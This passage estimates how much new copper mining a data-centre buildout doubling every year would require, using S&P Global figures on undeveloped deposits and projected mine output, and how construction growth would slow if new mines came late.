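Even with an early start, the number of new mines would have to grow with the buildout. If the buildout doubled every year, data centres would need another 2.8 million tonnes of copper in the year after they reached the limit, equal to the output of about 19 average deposits. They would need the output of 37 more deposits the following year and another 74 the year after that. Opening all 165 undeveloped deposits on S&P Global's list at once would cover a little over three doublings.

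If new mines came late, construction would slow rather than stop. S&P Global's forecast for 2030 implies that copper mines will raise their annual output by about 800,000 tonnes each year until then. If data centres were using 2.8 million tonnes a year and took all of the increase, they could grow by 29% in the first year, fast enough to double in under three years if that rate held. The growth rate would then fall each year unless mining companies opened mines faster or engineers found ways to use less copper.
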